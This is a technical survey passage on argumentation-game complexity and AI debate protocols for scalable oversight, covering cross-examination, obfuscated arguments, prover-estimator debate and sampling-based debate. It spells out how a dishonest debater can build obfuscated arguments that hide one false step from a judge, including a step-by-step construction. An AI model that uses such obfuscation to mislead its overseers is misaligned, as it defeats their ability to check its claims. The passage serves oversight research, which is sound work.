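For preferred extensions of such frameworks, *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (Xu and Luo, 2026) gives Π¹₁ as an upper bound for skeptical acceptance and leaves the exact level open. The unfolded definition behind the acceptance game gives a tighter upper bound. Suppose each argument has finitely many attackers. If, for every finite subset of an infinite set S, some admissible set contains that subset and a, then some admissible set contains all of S and a. So a is skeptically accepted exactly when, for every finite set D, either no admissible set contains D or some admissible set contains both D and a. A finite search can confirm the first alternative if it is true and refute the second if it is false. The condition therefore has the form "for all, there exists" over numbers alone,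 with no quantifier over infinite sets. This does not show that the problem is complete for that form.

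## What one line of play shows the judge

The judge in the acceptance game checks two sets, but skeptical acceptance depends on every set that Challenger could have named and every reply that Defender could have given.

### What each outcome proves

The game can end in three ways, none of which generally proves whether a is skeptically accepted:

| How the game ends | What the judge knows | What remains open |
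|---|---|---|
| Challenger's set S contains a or is not admissible | S is no counterexample | Whether some other set is |
| Defender answers S with a larger admissible set T | S is not preferred, so it is no counterexample | Whether some other set is |
| S passes the test but T does not | S is admissible and lacks a | Whether S is preferred |

When T fails, the judge knows very little for certain, since the empty set is also admissible and lacks a. The judge knows that Defender didn't name a larger admissible set, but not whether one exists.

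The same transcript can lead to a correct verdict in one framework and a wrong one in another, as frameworks A and B show. They differ only in whether x′ or x attacks c₂, and f is skeptically accepted in A but not in B. Suppose Challenger names {x} and Defender answers {x, y′, f}. This answer is admissible in both frameworks, so Defender wins both games, but the verdict is correct only for A. In B, Challenger overlooked {x′}. Now suppose Challenger names {x′} and Defender again answers {x, y′, f}. The answer doesn't contain x′, so Challenger wins both games, but the verdict is correct only for B. In A, Defender overlooked {x′, y, f}.

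Both wrong verdicts come from a mistake by the loser. If Challenger makes a winning move whenever one exists, a win for Defender means there was none, so a is skeptically accepted. It doesn't matter how Defender found T, because the judge has checked it. If Defender finds a larger admissible set whenever one exists, a win for Challenger means S is preferred, even if Challenger picked S at random. The same reasoning covers longer debates, since a player who starts in a winning position and makes no mistakes cannot lose. The judge doesn't know in advance who will lose, so the judge needs both players to play optimally.

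With a single "there exists" move, a successful move is a certificate, but a failed one shows only that the player didn't find a certificate. Some plays of the acceptance game also contain a certificate. If T contains a, it proves that a is credulously accepted. If S is a stable extension without a, or an admissible set that attacks a, then S alone proves that a is not skeptically accepted, and the judge can ignore T. In framework B, {x′} is neither of these, so the judge has to rely on Defender's failure to answer it.

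How much one move can prove also depends on what the judge can compute afterwards. In a value-based framework, each argument promotes a value, and an attack fails if the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. Dunne and Bench-Capon discuss an example in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, where Hal, a diabetic, can save his life only by taking insulin from Carla's house. One argument is that Hal must not take it because it is Carla's property. To show that some audience rejects this argument, it is enough to name the ranking that puts property above life. Under that ranking, the argument that Hal must replace the insulin later defeats it. If no cycle of attacks stays within a single value, each ranking gives exactly one preferred extension, which the judge can compute quickly, so nobody needs to reply. But if nobody names such a ranking, that doesn't prove that every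 audience accepts the argument, and with ten values there are 3,628,800 rankings to consider.

### The search behind each move

The players and the judge face problems of very different difficulty:

| Who | Task | Complexity of the underlying question |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Find a preferred extension without a | Whether one exists is Σ_2 P-complete |
| Defender | Find an admissible set larger than S | Whether one exists is NP-complete |
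| Judge | Check S and T | In P |

Challenger's question is whether skeptical acceptance fails, and Defender's is whether S is not preferred. Challenger has the harder task because it needs an S that Defender cannot answer, and testing each candidate requires carrying out Defender's search as well. Even if Challenger could do that search instantly, it might have exponentially many candidates to test.

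To see how this can fail, take a framework that encodes a "for all, there exists" formula in which Challenger sets 20 variables, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible settings. If Defender can make the formula true after all of them but one, f is not skeptically accepted, but Challenger has only one winning move. A Challenger who tries 1,000 different settings at random finds that move with probability 1,000/1,048,576, or about 0.1%. Otherwise a competent Defender wins, and the judge wrongly concludes that f is skeptically accepted. Challenger would have to try 524,288 settings for an even chance of finding the winning move.

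How much the judge should learn from Defender's win depends on how likely Challenger was to find a refutation if one existed. Suppose the judge starts out thinking it equally likely that f is skeptically accepted and that exactly one setting refutes it. Suppose also that Defender always finds a reply if there is one. With the Challenger who tries 1,000 settings, a win for Defender raises the probability of acceptance from 50% to about 50.02%. With a Challenger who would find the refutation 99% of the time, the same win raises it to about 99%, even though the two transcripts can be identical.

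Repeating the debate helps only if Challenger makes a new choice of settings each time. If it independently chooses 1,000 settings in each of 1,000 debates, its chance of finding the refutation at least once rises to about 61%. If it tries the same 1,000 settings every time, the chance stays at 0.1%. Counting wins would mislead the judge, since a single sound refutation outweighs 999 wins for Defender.

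Irving and colleagues draw a more hopeful comparison with Go. An amateur who watches one game between two professionals can see who won, and the winner is probably the better player, even though the amateur cannot evaluate the moves. But Irving and colleagues also note that it is hard to know which moves were mistakes, even after the game. The judge in the acceptance game has the same difficulty. Checking that T beats S is easy, but to recognise S as a mistake, the judge would have to know that a better set exists, and finding that out is Challenger's search problem.

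Sometimes a judge can safely learn from a move that a player did not make. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people debate whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge cannot see the photograph, but each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice makes a false claim about a pixel's colour, Bob can win by revealing that pixel. If he doesn't, the judge can take the claim as true. This inference works because Bob can see the photograph and needs no search to check one pixel. When Defender fails to name a good T, the judge can conclude that none exists only if Defender would have found one if there were one.

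### Disputes that prove their result

Vreeswijk and Prakken outlined a different kind of game, in which bad play cannot produce the wrong winner. Dunne and Bench-Capon (2001), in *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes*, gave it precise rules. "Immediate response" means that players reply to the argument their opponent has just put forward. Defender asserts an argument x and tries to build an admissible set around it. There are three kinds of move:

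- **Counter.** Either player names an argument that attacks the opponent's last one. Defender's arguments must not conflict with each other, and Challenger may not use an argument that Defender's set already attacks.
- **Back up.** If Challenger cannot attack Defender's last argument, Challenger goes back to the most recent one that is open to a new attack. Defender keeps the set built so far.
- **Retract.** If Defender has no reply, Defender gives up everything except x and starts again. From then on, Defender may not build any set that contains the abandoned one.

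A player with no legal move loses. Defender cannot retract when only x is left.

In one of Dunne and Bench-Capon's examples, y and z attack x, both u and v attack y, w attacks z, and v and w attack each other. Challenger opens with y, and Defender mistakenly answers with v. Challenger backs up and attacks x with z. Defender's only answer to z is w, which conflicts with v, so Defender has to retract. Challenger plays y again, Defender answers with u, Challenger plays z, and Defender answers with w. Challenger has no moves left. The dispute took eight moves, and it would have taken four if Defender had chosen u at the start. Either way, Defender ends up with the admissible set {x, u, w}.

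Dunne and Bench-Capon prove that all finished disputes over the same argument x have the same winner. When Defender wins, Challenger has run out of attacks, so Defender's final set is admissible and certifies that x is credulously accepted.

Challenger cannot win if an admissible set R contains x. To win, Challenger would have to get Defender stuck at some point with a set inside R. The first time this happens, Challenger has just attacked a member of R, and because R is admissible, it contains an argument that attacks back. That argument conflicts with nothing in Defender's set. No earlier retraction rules it out either, because Defender has not yet retracted any set inside R. So Defender has a legal reply and is not stuck.

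A mistake can therefore lengthen a dispute but cannot change its result. The judge only needs to check that every move followed the rules, not how well the players searched.

### Why Challenger may need exponentially many moves

The shortest dispute that Defender wins takes 2k moves, where k is the number of arguments other than x in the smallest admissible set containing x. That is four moves in the example above, and at most 2(n − 1) in a framework of n arguments. Finding this short dispute may still be hard, because it means finding the admissible set.

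When Challenger wins, the dispute has to rule out every admissible set that contains x. Dunne and Bench-Capon illustrate this with a formula of four clauses: "y or z", "y or not z", "not y or z" and "not y or not z". No setting of y and z makes all four true. The framework follows the same pattern as A and B, but without the blocker. Defender asserts that the formula can be true and answers each clause with one of its literals:

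| Attempt | Clauses that Challenger raises | Defender's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | y or z; not y or z; not y or not z | y, then z | Defender gives up y and z together |
| Second | y or z; y or not z | z | Defender gives up z |
| Third | y or z; not y or z | y | Defender gives up y |
| Fourth | y or z | none | Challenger wins |

This takes 15 moves, including the three retractions. In the second attempt, Defender can answer "y or not z" only with y, but has already given up the combination of y and z.

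With more variables, there can be far more combinations to rule out. A dispute that Challenger wins proves that an argument is not credulously accepted, and deciding whether this is so is coNP-complete. If such proofs always had polynomial length, NP would equal coNP. Dunne and Bench-Capon prove, without assuming that the two classes differ, that some disputes under the rules above are exponentially long.

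A dispute can be translated into a proof in the sequent calculus, a standard system of formal logic introduced by Gentzen. Each retraction becomes a statement about the formula, for example that y and z together make the fourth clause false. Later statements build on earlier ones until the proof establishes that no setting of the variables makes the formula true. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the proof has at most 2n + m more steps than the dispute has moves.

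The translated proof never uses the cut rule, which allows proving an intermediate result and then using it to derive something else. Every provable formula has a proof without this rule, but Urquhart had found formulas whose shortest proofs without it are exponentially long, even though they have polynomial-length proofs with it. Disputes over those formulas must therefore be exponentially long.

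Small changes to the rules would not help much. Dunne and Bench-Capon note that letting Defender return to an intermediate position after a retraction, instead of starting again from x, shortens disputes by at most a polynomial factor. They also consider "reasonable" rules in general, which must make it easy to check that a move is legal, so a single move cannot, for example, depend on solving an NP-hard problem. They think it unlikely that any such rules settle every dispute in polynomially many moves, because NP would then equal coNP.

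Challenger may also be unable to find a short winning dispute even when one exists. Dunne and Bench-Capon leave open whether an algorithm can always find a winning dispute for Challenger in time polynomial in the number of arguments and the length of the shortest such dispute.

### Disputes over skeptical acceptance

The same rules can sometimes settle skeptical acceptance, which is whether an argument x belongs to every preferred extension. We add a new argument r that only x attacks, and we hold a dispute over r. The player who denies that x is skeptically accepted defends r, and needs an admissible set that attacks x. If the defence succeeds, x is not skeptically accepted.

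If the defence of r fails, no admissible set attacks x. In a coherent framework, this proves that x is skeptically accepted, because a preferred extension without x would be stable and so would attack x. In other frameworks, a preferred extension can leave x out without attacking it. In framework B, for example, only c₁ and c₂ attack f, and no admissible set contains either, so the defence of r fails. The dispute ends in favour of f, even though {x′} is a preferred extension without f. Dunne and Bench-Capon therefore describe the skeptical game as incomplete for frameworks that are not coherent.

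Coherent frameworks do occur in applications. In *A dialectical formalisation of preferred subtheories reasoning under resource bounds*, van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil study arguments built from logical formulas with different priorities. The preferred and stable extensions of these frameworks are the same. They still consider preferred semantics better suited to dialogue, because showing that a set is stable requires accounting for every argument in the framework. A dispute over admissibility involves only the arguments that the players raise.

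Different rules might make the skeptical game work for all frameworks, but some disputes would probably have to be very long, because short proofs of skeptical acceptance would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Dunne and Bench-Capon expect that, in general, proofs of skeptical acceptance and proofs against it both need exponential length.

### Why a debate can be shorter than a dispute

The acceptance game always ends after two moves, but a dispute over the same question may need exponentially many. A finished dispute can be that long because it contains the search, which the players in a debate do before they speak.

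In a one-move debate about the formula with four clauses, Defender names a set containing the formula's argument and loses because the judge finds that the set isn't admissible. This shows the judge only that this set fails, while the 15 moves of the dispute show that every set fails. A debate about a formula with 50 variables still needs only one move, however long the dispute would be.

Irving and colleagues think that long arguments are usually long because they cover many lines of reasoning, and that debates can be short because they follow only one. To keep a debate to one line, they don't let debaters change course. If Alice responds to Bali in the vacation debate by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. In a dispute, Defender could retract Alaska and start again. Ruling out such second attempts saves a lot of time, but it also means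 that a debater can't repair a bad opening move.

Irving and colleagues concede that this rule would be unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn from each other. They have in mind debaters at the end of training who already use the best arguments available.

### Cross-examination

So far, the judge has read the whole transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how little of it the judge needs to read. They define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that the judge must read to decide correctly under optimal play. The judge can choose each bit after seeing the previous ones, and the transcript can be any length.

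To keep this number low, the debaters do the judge's computation. The computation can be written as a circuit of m gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice, who argues for no, writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts her values or points to a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ m bits, and the values of that gate and its two inputs, for a total of log₂ m + 3 bits. Bob also wins by pointing to the output gate if Alice has given it the value 1, because 1 means yes.

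The formula "(x or y) and (x or not y)" has three gates. When x and y are both true, the formula is true, but Alice wants the judge to say no. She claims that "x or not y" is false, and therefore that the whole formula is false. Her value for the final "and" follows from the values she gave for its inputs. But "x or not y" cannot be false when x is true, so Bob points to that gate and wins.

If Alice's result is false, Bob can always point to a gate whose stated value doesn't follow from its inputs. The first gate with a wrong value, counting from the circuit's inputs towards its output, is one, because the values feeding into it are correct. If all of Alice's values are correct, there is no such gate.

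The same method works for the acceptance game. With 1,000 arguments, there are a million possible attacks, and the judge's circuit needs about eight gates for each. Four gates check S and four check T. In each group of four, two find the arguments that the set attacks and two find the arguments that attack it. The circuit therefore has about eight million gates, fewer than 2^23. After naming S and hearing T, Challenger writes down the value of every gate, and Defender points to one. The judge reads at most 26 bits, instead of both sets and the whole list of attacks.

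The two extra moves add another way for the game to go wrong. In the original game, the judge checked T, so Defender could not get an inadmissible T accepted. With cross-examination, the judge discovers a false gate value only if the opponent points it out. Finding the faulty gate is much easier than searching for S, because a player only has to repeat the judge's computation. A Challenger who cannot find one setting among 2^20 can still do that.

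Cross-examination cannot make up for Challenger's poor search. The 26 bits can establish for the judge that T beats S, but not whether Challenger overlooked a better set.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol that follows one path through the circuit. If Alice says that an "and" gate has the value 0, at least one of its inputs must be 0, so she points to one. If that input is an "or" gate, Bob has to point to one of its inputs that is 1. They take turns until they reach a bit of the question, and the judge reads the whole path and that bit. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge reads 1,001 bits this way, compared with 23 when all the gates are written down.

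### How few bits are enough

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is that the problems with debate query complexity O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class contains the problems solvable with polynomial memory and a polynomial-length advice string that depends only on the length of the question.

Half of the theorem follows from cross-examination. Every problem in PSPACE has a debate with a polynomial-time judge, and the judge's computation on questions of length n fits in a circuit of at most n^c gates for some fixed c. With cross-examination, the judge needs to read only about log₂(n^c) = c·log₂ n bits.

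For the other half, suppose a judge reads a·log₂ n bits. Each bit can send the judge to one of two places next, so there are fewer than n^a places the judge could ever read. A table of polynomial size can therefore describe everything the judge might do, and this table is the advice. The debaters can skip the exchanges the judge could never read, which leaves a debate of polynomial length.

Counting places also gives a lower bound. A judge who reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ places. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must be able to reach each of them, so ℓ is at least log₂ n. A judge who may toss coins and err up to a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

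The proof for judges who toss coins uses two questions that differ in one bit and have opposite answers. One debater plays as if the first question had been asked, and the other as if the second had. Whichever question is real, the debater on the correct side has played honestly and the other has bluffed. Both cases produce the same transcript, so the judge has to read the bit that differs to tell them apart.

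Frameworks A and B give a small example of this. Challenger names {x′} and Defender answers {x′, y, f}. This reply is correct in A but incorrect in B, where nothing in Defender's set attacks c₂. Since the two sets are the same in both frameworks, the judge has to look up whether x′ attacks c₂ to tell the cases apart.

For a question of a million bits, log₂ n is about 20. This is a lower bound on the number of queries, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 are enough however complex the problem is. The number that cross-examination guarantees will be enough depends on the size of the judge's circuit. It is 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. Even 43 is very few, and the judge uses all but three of those bits only to find the single step to check.

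Closing the remaining gap would be hard. Proving that a problem in NP requires log₂ n + 6 bits would also prove that it needs circuits of at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for any explicit problem is about 5n.

The method needs a computation that the debaters can write down gate by gate, but nobody has a circuit for a human judge. Li and colleagues instead treat human judgment as an oracle that answers particular yes-or-no questions. They measure a debate by the number of these answers it needs.

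Cross-examination can also handle random steps, where a dishonest debater might otherwise choose improbable outcomes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines a version in which one debater states the probability of each next bit in a computation. The bit is drawn at random with that probability unless the second debater objects, in which case the judge rules only on that claim. If the second debater never objects, the judge checks none of the stated probabilities and relies entirely on that debater to have noticed any false one.

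Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their results for debaters with unlimited computing power. They list as open problems whether a logarithmic number of bits is also enough for debaters with limited computing power and for debates between real language models.

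## When the debaters cannot carry out the search

Defender can lose the acceptance game even when its claim is true and it knows this. One example uses a 2,048-bit number N that is the product of two large primes, and a formula that is true exactly when its variables encode two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is N. A standard translation writes the multiplication as a list of clauses, with extra variables for the intermediate digits, so the reduction with one blocker can turn the formula into a framework. Defender controls all the variables, so the blocker keeps every literal out of any admissible set that lacks f, the argument that the formula is true. The only admissible sets are therefore the empty set and sets that contain f and encode a factorisation. Since N has such a factorisation, every preferred extension contains f, so f is skeptically accepted.

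Challenger names the empty set. Defender can win only by naming a larger admissible set, which requires factoring N, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that. Both players know that N is composite, because the Miller–Rabin test quickly shows this without finding any factors. But the rules accept only a larger admissible set as a reply, and Defender cannot find one, so the judge declares Challenger the winner.

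Challenger's move took no effort, and neither player can find the refutation. The hope behind debate was that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, but here refuting the lie is harder.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Adding moves does not obviously help. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano considered a debate about whether RSA-2048, a number of this kind, has any prime factors. The dishonest debater says it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which could also factor the number. If the debaters keep splitting, the honest one has to guess each time.

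Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The argument has very few false steps among many true ones. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows where the error is.

The honest debater can also offer an argument, a proof that the primality test works. The dishonest debater can then make the same objection the honest debater made, that some step must be wrong, without saying which. In both cases the judge faces a long argument, one debater who trusts it, and another who insists that it contains an error somewhere. Checking one step will rarely reveal which argument is flawed, because all the steps of the honest argument and almost all the steps of the dishonest one are correct.

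A judge might still see through this example, because factoring a number is well known to be much harder than testing whether it is prime. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by their experiments, in which people debated physics problems before non-expert judges. They found they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying.

They also give a recipe for doing so in formal logic. Let F be the false claim that the dishonest debater has to defend. The debater picks an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims: "A" and "if A, then F". Together they imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false, but to know which, one has to know whether A is true. The debater then splits both claims in the same way, using two more such statements, B and C:

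| What is true | The only false claim of the four |
|---|---|
| B but not A | If B, then A |
| Neither A nor B | If "if B, then A", then A |
| A and C | If C, then "if A, then F" |
| A but not C | If "if C, then 'if A, then F'", then "if A, then F" |

Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, one of which is false. Debaters who cannot determine whether the added statements are true can only guess which claim is false, and each guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right.

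The theorem that debates reach PSPACE assumes that the debaters always know the best move. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is NP with a checker who may toss coins. A long debate would then achieve little more than a single move. They expect judges to be able to trust arguments small enough that a random search would find an error, and arguments robust enough that they fail only if many of their steps are false. Three later protocols build on these two exceptions.

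### Writing the whole argument out

The first protocol relies on arguments of manageable size. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which appeared in 2023 and at a conference in 2024, considers computations in which some steps ask for a human judgment, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes out the whole computation, predicting the human answer wherever it calls for one.
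2. Bob points to a step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, which takes at most one human answer.

This is cross-examination again, but with a limit on the honest debater's work. If the computation has T steps, the honest debater needs about T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. As before, Bob only has to repeat the computation to find a false step.

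The dishonest debater cannot succeed by obfuscation here because they have to write out the whole argument. Arguing by trial division that N has no factors would take a transcript of roughly 2^1024 lines. The Miller–Rabin test has a transcript of reasonable length, so a debater who runs it can defend the claim that N is composite.

People's answers vary, so a second version of the protocol works with probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine improves learning, and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in one of them. The debaters then draw the answer for that step at random, using her probability. Each contributes a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and keep only the fractional part, so neither can control the result. If Bob disputes the probability, he stops the debate and the judge asks a sample of people. Alice wins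 if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

Small errors in many such probabilities can add up. The theorem therefore requires that if each probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer is off by at most Kδ. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K². For an arbitrary computation of T steps, K can be as large as T, so the method saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T. Even with K = 1, the judge needs about 20 million answers under the constants in the published protocol, though proofs often use constants far larger than necessary.

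The main limitation is that a human-checkable argument of polynomial length must exist, and the honest debater must have it. In another version, Alice first supplies a solution and then the argument that it is correct, but the theorem takes the solution as given, so this version would not help Defender find the factors of N. Skeptical acceptance in general is also out of reach, because short proofs of it would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

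Even when such an argument exists, it may be too long to write. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that solve a problem in t steps that no human can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the human-checkable version might have t^100 steps, which is still polynomial in t. Even for t = 10, that is too many steps to write out.

Ideally, Alice would write the short version and expand only the step Bob disputes. If the short version has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 steps that a human can check, she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But this brings back the original problem, because Alice can fill the short version with answers to questions that neither debater can settle, one of them wrong, and Bob would have to expand every step to find it.

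*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer questions of that type. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If she claims that it has no factors, he reveals the primes. This works only if Bob can make up questions that look just like the disputed ones and whose answers he knows. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, making up such questions is too hard.

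### Giving each part a probability

The other two protocols rely on robustness. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, first released in 2025 and revised in July 2026, Bob no longer has to say which part of Alice's argument is wrong. He only has to say how likely each part is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
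2. Alice splits the claim in dispute into q subclaims, whose answers determine whether the claim is true.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim, and after d levels the judge settles the last one.

At the last level, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she did not. At earlier levels, Bob's old probability for a claim is compared with the one implied by his new probabilities for its parts, and Alice can gain if the two are inconsistent.

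Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with 100 subclaims, and both debaters know that one subclaim is false but not which one. Bob gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by one percentage point and she gains almost nothing. If she obfuscates again at the next level, his error shrinks to about a hundredth of a percentage point.

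A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and her claim needs every one of them. Bob says that exactly one is false and could be any of them, so he again gives each a 99% chance of being true. He is off by only one percentage point on each subclaim, but his estimates together imply that her claim is certainly false.

The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires her splits to be stable. A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. In the example with 100 subclaims, ρ is 100. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so when Bob has to give an honest estimate or face the judge, Alice gains more than she lost at earlier levels.

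An honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does, if her splits are stable and she can answer all the subclaims. A dishonest Alice can expect less. If she answers only 90% of questions correctly, a suitable Bob can hold her average reward to about 90% of that amount, even if her splits are unstable. Stability thus affects only which true claims Alice can defend, and she loses if she knows only unstable arguments for a true claim.

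This guarantee holds on average over a collection of questions, so the debate can go wrong on a particular one. It also holds only for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here Alice, commits to a strategy and the other, Bob, then chooses the best reply to it. Bob's strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way. The proof constructs his strategy by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so it shows that a good strategy of limited size exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it.

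The bound on Bob's size also grows with 2^(3q), because he has to give a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10^89 for 99. The method is therefore suitable only when a claim is split into a few subclaims.

The main theorem was originally wrong because the definition of stability used conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and helped correct it by using the separate probability of each subclaim instead.

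### Sampling the parts

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of problems. In this protocol, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with some subclaims more likely to be picked than others. He does not need to know where the flaw is or have estimates of probabilities.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support some method, and says that 66 of them do. If most do not, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, and the chance that she is wrong about it is at least 17/66, or about 26%. If Alice had said that 50 papers support the method, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it might be only 2%. Under the new rules, he can then object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses at once.

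Fractional block sensitivity measures this for any rule that derives the answer to a claim from the answers to its parts. Let f be the rule and z the list of yes-or-no answers that Alice gives. A set B of subclaims is sensitive if reversing exactly the answers in B changes the result. Now give every subclaim i a weight t_i of at least 0, so that the weights in each sensitive set add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity of f at z is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

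fbs_z(f) = min Σ_i t_i, where Σ_{i∈B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive set B.

| Rule and answers | Smallest sensitive sets | Best weights | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 must be true, and all are | Any one subclaim | 1 on each | 99 |
| Most of 99 must be true, and 50 are | Any one of the 50 | 1 on each of the 50 | 50 |
| Most of 99 must be true, and 66 are | Any 17 of the 66 | 1/17 on each of the 66 | 66/17, about 3.9 |
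| All 99 must be true, and one is false | The false one | 1 on the false one | 1 |

An equivalent definition starts from the sensitive sets. Each set gets a weight, the weights of the sets containing any one subclaim must add up to at most 1, and the sensitivity is the largest possible total weight. If the weights could only be 0 or 1, this total would be the largest number of sensitive sets that don't overlap. The two definitions give the same number because fractional weights are allowed. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that a split is ρ-stable exactly when its sensitivity at the true answers is at most ρ.

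The debate has d levels, and the debaters agree on a limit ρ beforehand. At each level:

1. Alice splits the claim in dispute and answers every subclaim. If her answers do not imply her answer to the claim, she loses.
2. Bob computes the sensitivity at her answers. If it exceeds ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with a chance proportional to its weight, and the debate continues with that one.

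After the last level, a human judges the remaining subclaim, and Alice wins if the verdict agrees with her answer.

To see why this catches false answers, suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, and let B be the set of subclaims that she has answered wrongly. Correcting all of them would change the result from her wrong answer to the right one, so B is a sensitive set. The weights in B therefore add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob's pick lands in B with probability at least 1/ρ. If it does, Alice is again defending a wrong answer, and the same argument applies at the next level. She is still defending one after d levels, or has already lost, with probability at least

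(1/ρ)^d = ρ^−d.

With 99 subclaims at each of five levels, the full tree ends in 99^5 = 9,509,900,499 claims. If the sensitivity is at most 4 at each level, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/4^5, or 1 in 1,024. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that her answer is false. About 4,700 debates raise the chance of catching a false answer to 99%, and the tree ends in about two million times as many claims.

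This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. Bob can follow the same sampling rule against every Alice. He must compute the weights, and with q subclaims there may be up to 2^q − 1 sensitive sets, but symmetric rules such as a majority vote have a simple formula.

The method otherwise has much the same limitations as prover-estimator debate. An honest Alice needs a decomposition with low sensitivity and must know the answers to all the subclaims on the path Bob takes. The number of debates also grows as ρ^d, so a few more levels can make the method impractical.

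### A matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if debaters and judge can learn about human judgment only by asking questions. Take a tree of claims in which every split has sensitivity at least ρ at the true answers and all the final questions are different. Treat Bob and the judge as one checker, who sees the whole tree, may question Alice freely, and asks for m human answers. If the checker is to be right with probability at least 1 − ε whatever the human answers are, then

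m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d.

The proof places an error where the checker seldom looks. The sensitivity of the whole tree is at least the product of the sensitivities at its levels, which is ρ^d. So for any way of choosing m questions, there is a sensitive set of final claims that the checker looks into with probability at most m/ρ^d. Reversing the human answers in exactly that set changes the correct answer to the original question, but the checker behaves as before unless one of its questions falls in the set.

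A tree with five levels, each with sensitivity 4, requires at least 820 human answers for an error rate of 10%. If all 99 subclaims have to be true at every level, the tree requires about 7.6 billion answers.

Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this bound even though its judge needs only one human answer, because the bound also counts the answers that Bob predicts for himself. Bob may have to go through all of them to find the false step. Li and colleagues note that on a tree with q subclaims per split, this search takes time proportional to q^d.

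### The sensitivity of skeptical acceptance

The following calculation applies Li and colleagues' measure to argumentation, which they do not do themselves. Suppose a framework encodes a "for all, there exists" formula in which Challenger sets m variables, and Alice claims that f is skeptically accepted. She can split this into two claims, that Defender has a reply whenever the first variable is true and that Defender has a reply whenever it is false. If the original claim is true, both halves are true, and making either one false would make the whole claim false. Each half therefore needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 2.

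Splitting on each variable in turn gives m levels. Each subclaim at the last level concerns one complete setting, and Alice can prove it by naming Defender's reply. The bound is then 2^m, which is also the number of settings, so sampling is no faster than trying every choice. Bob's rule amounts to tossing a coin for each variable, so he acts as a Challenger who names a setting at random. In framework B, where Challenger sets one variable, Bob finds the refutation {x′} half the time. Splitting on two variables at once does not help, since m/2 levels of sensitivity 4 give 4^(m/2) = 2^m.

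Whether a quantifier is expensive depends on whether the claim is true:

| Claim about a choice between two options | Correct answers for the two options | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| "Both work" is true | Yes and yes | 2 |
| "Both work" is false | At least one no | 1 |
| "At least one works" is true | At least one yes | 1 |
| "At least one works" is false | No and no | 2 |

The rows with low sensitivity are the ones in which an example settles the matter. If Alice argues that f is not skeptically accepted, she can point to Challenger's winning setting without adding any sensitivity, but she must then claim that every possible reply fails. That claim adds a sensitivity of 2^p, where p is the number of Defender's variables. Whether or not f is skeptically accepted, one of the two quantifiers adds high sensitivity.

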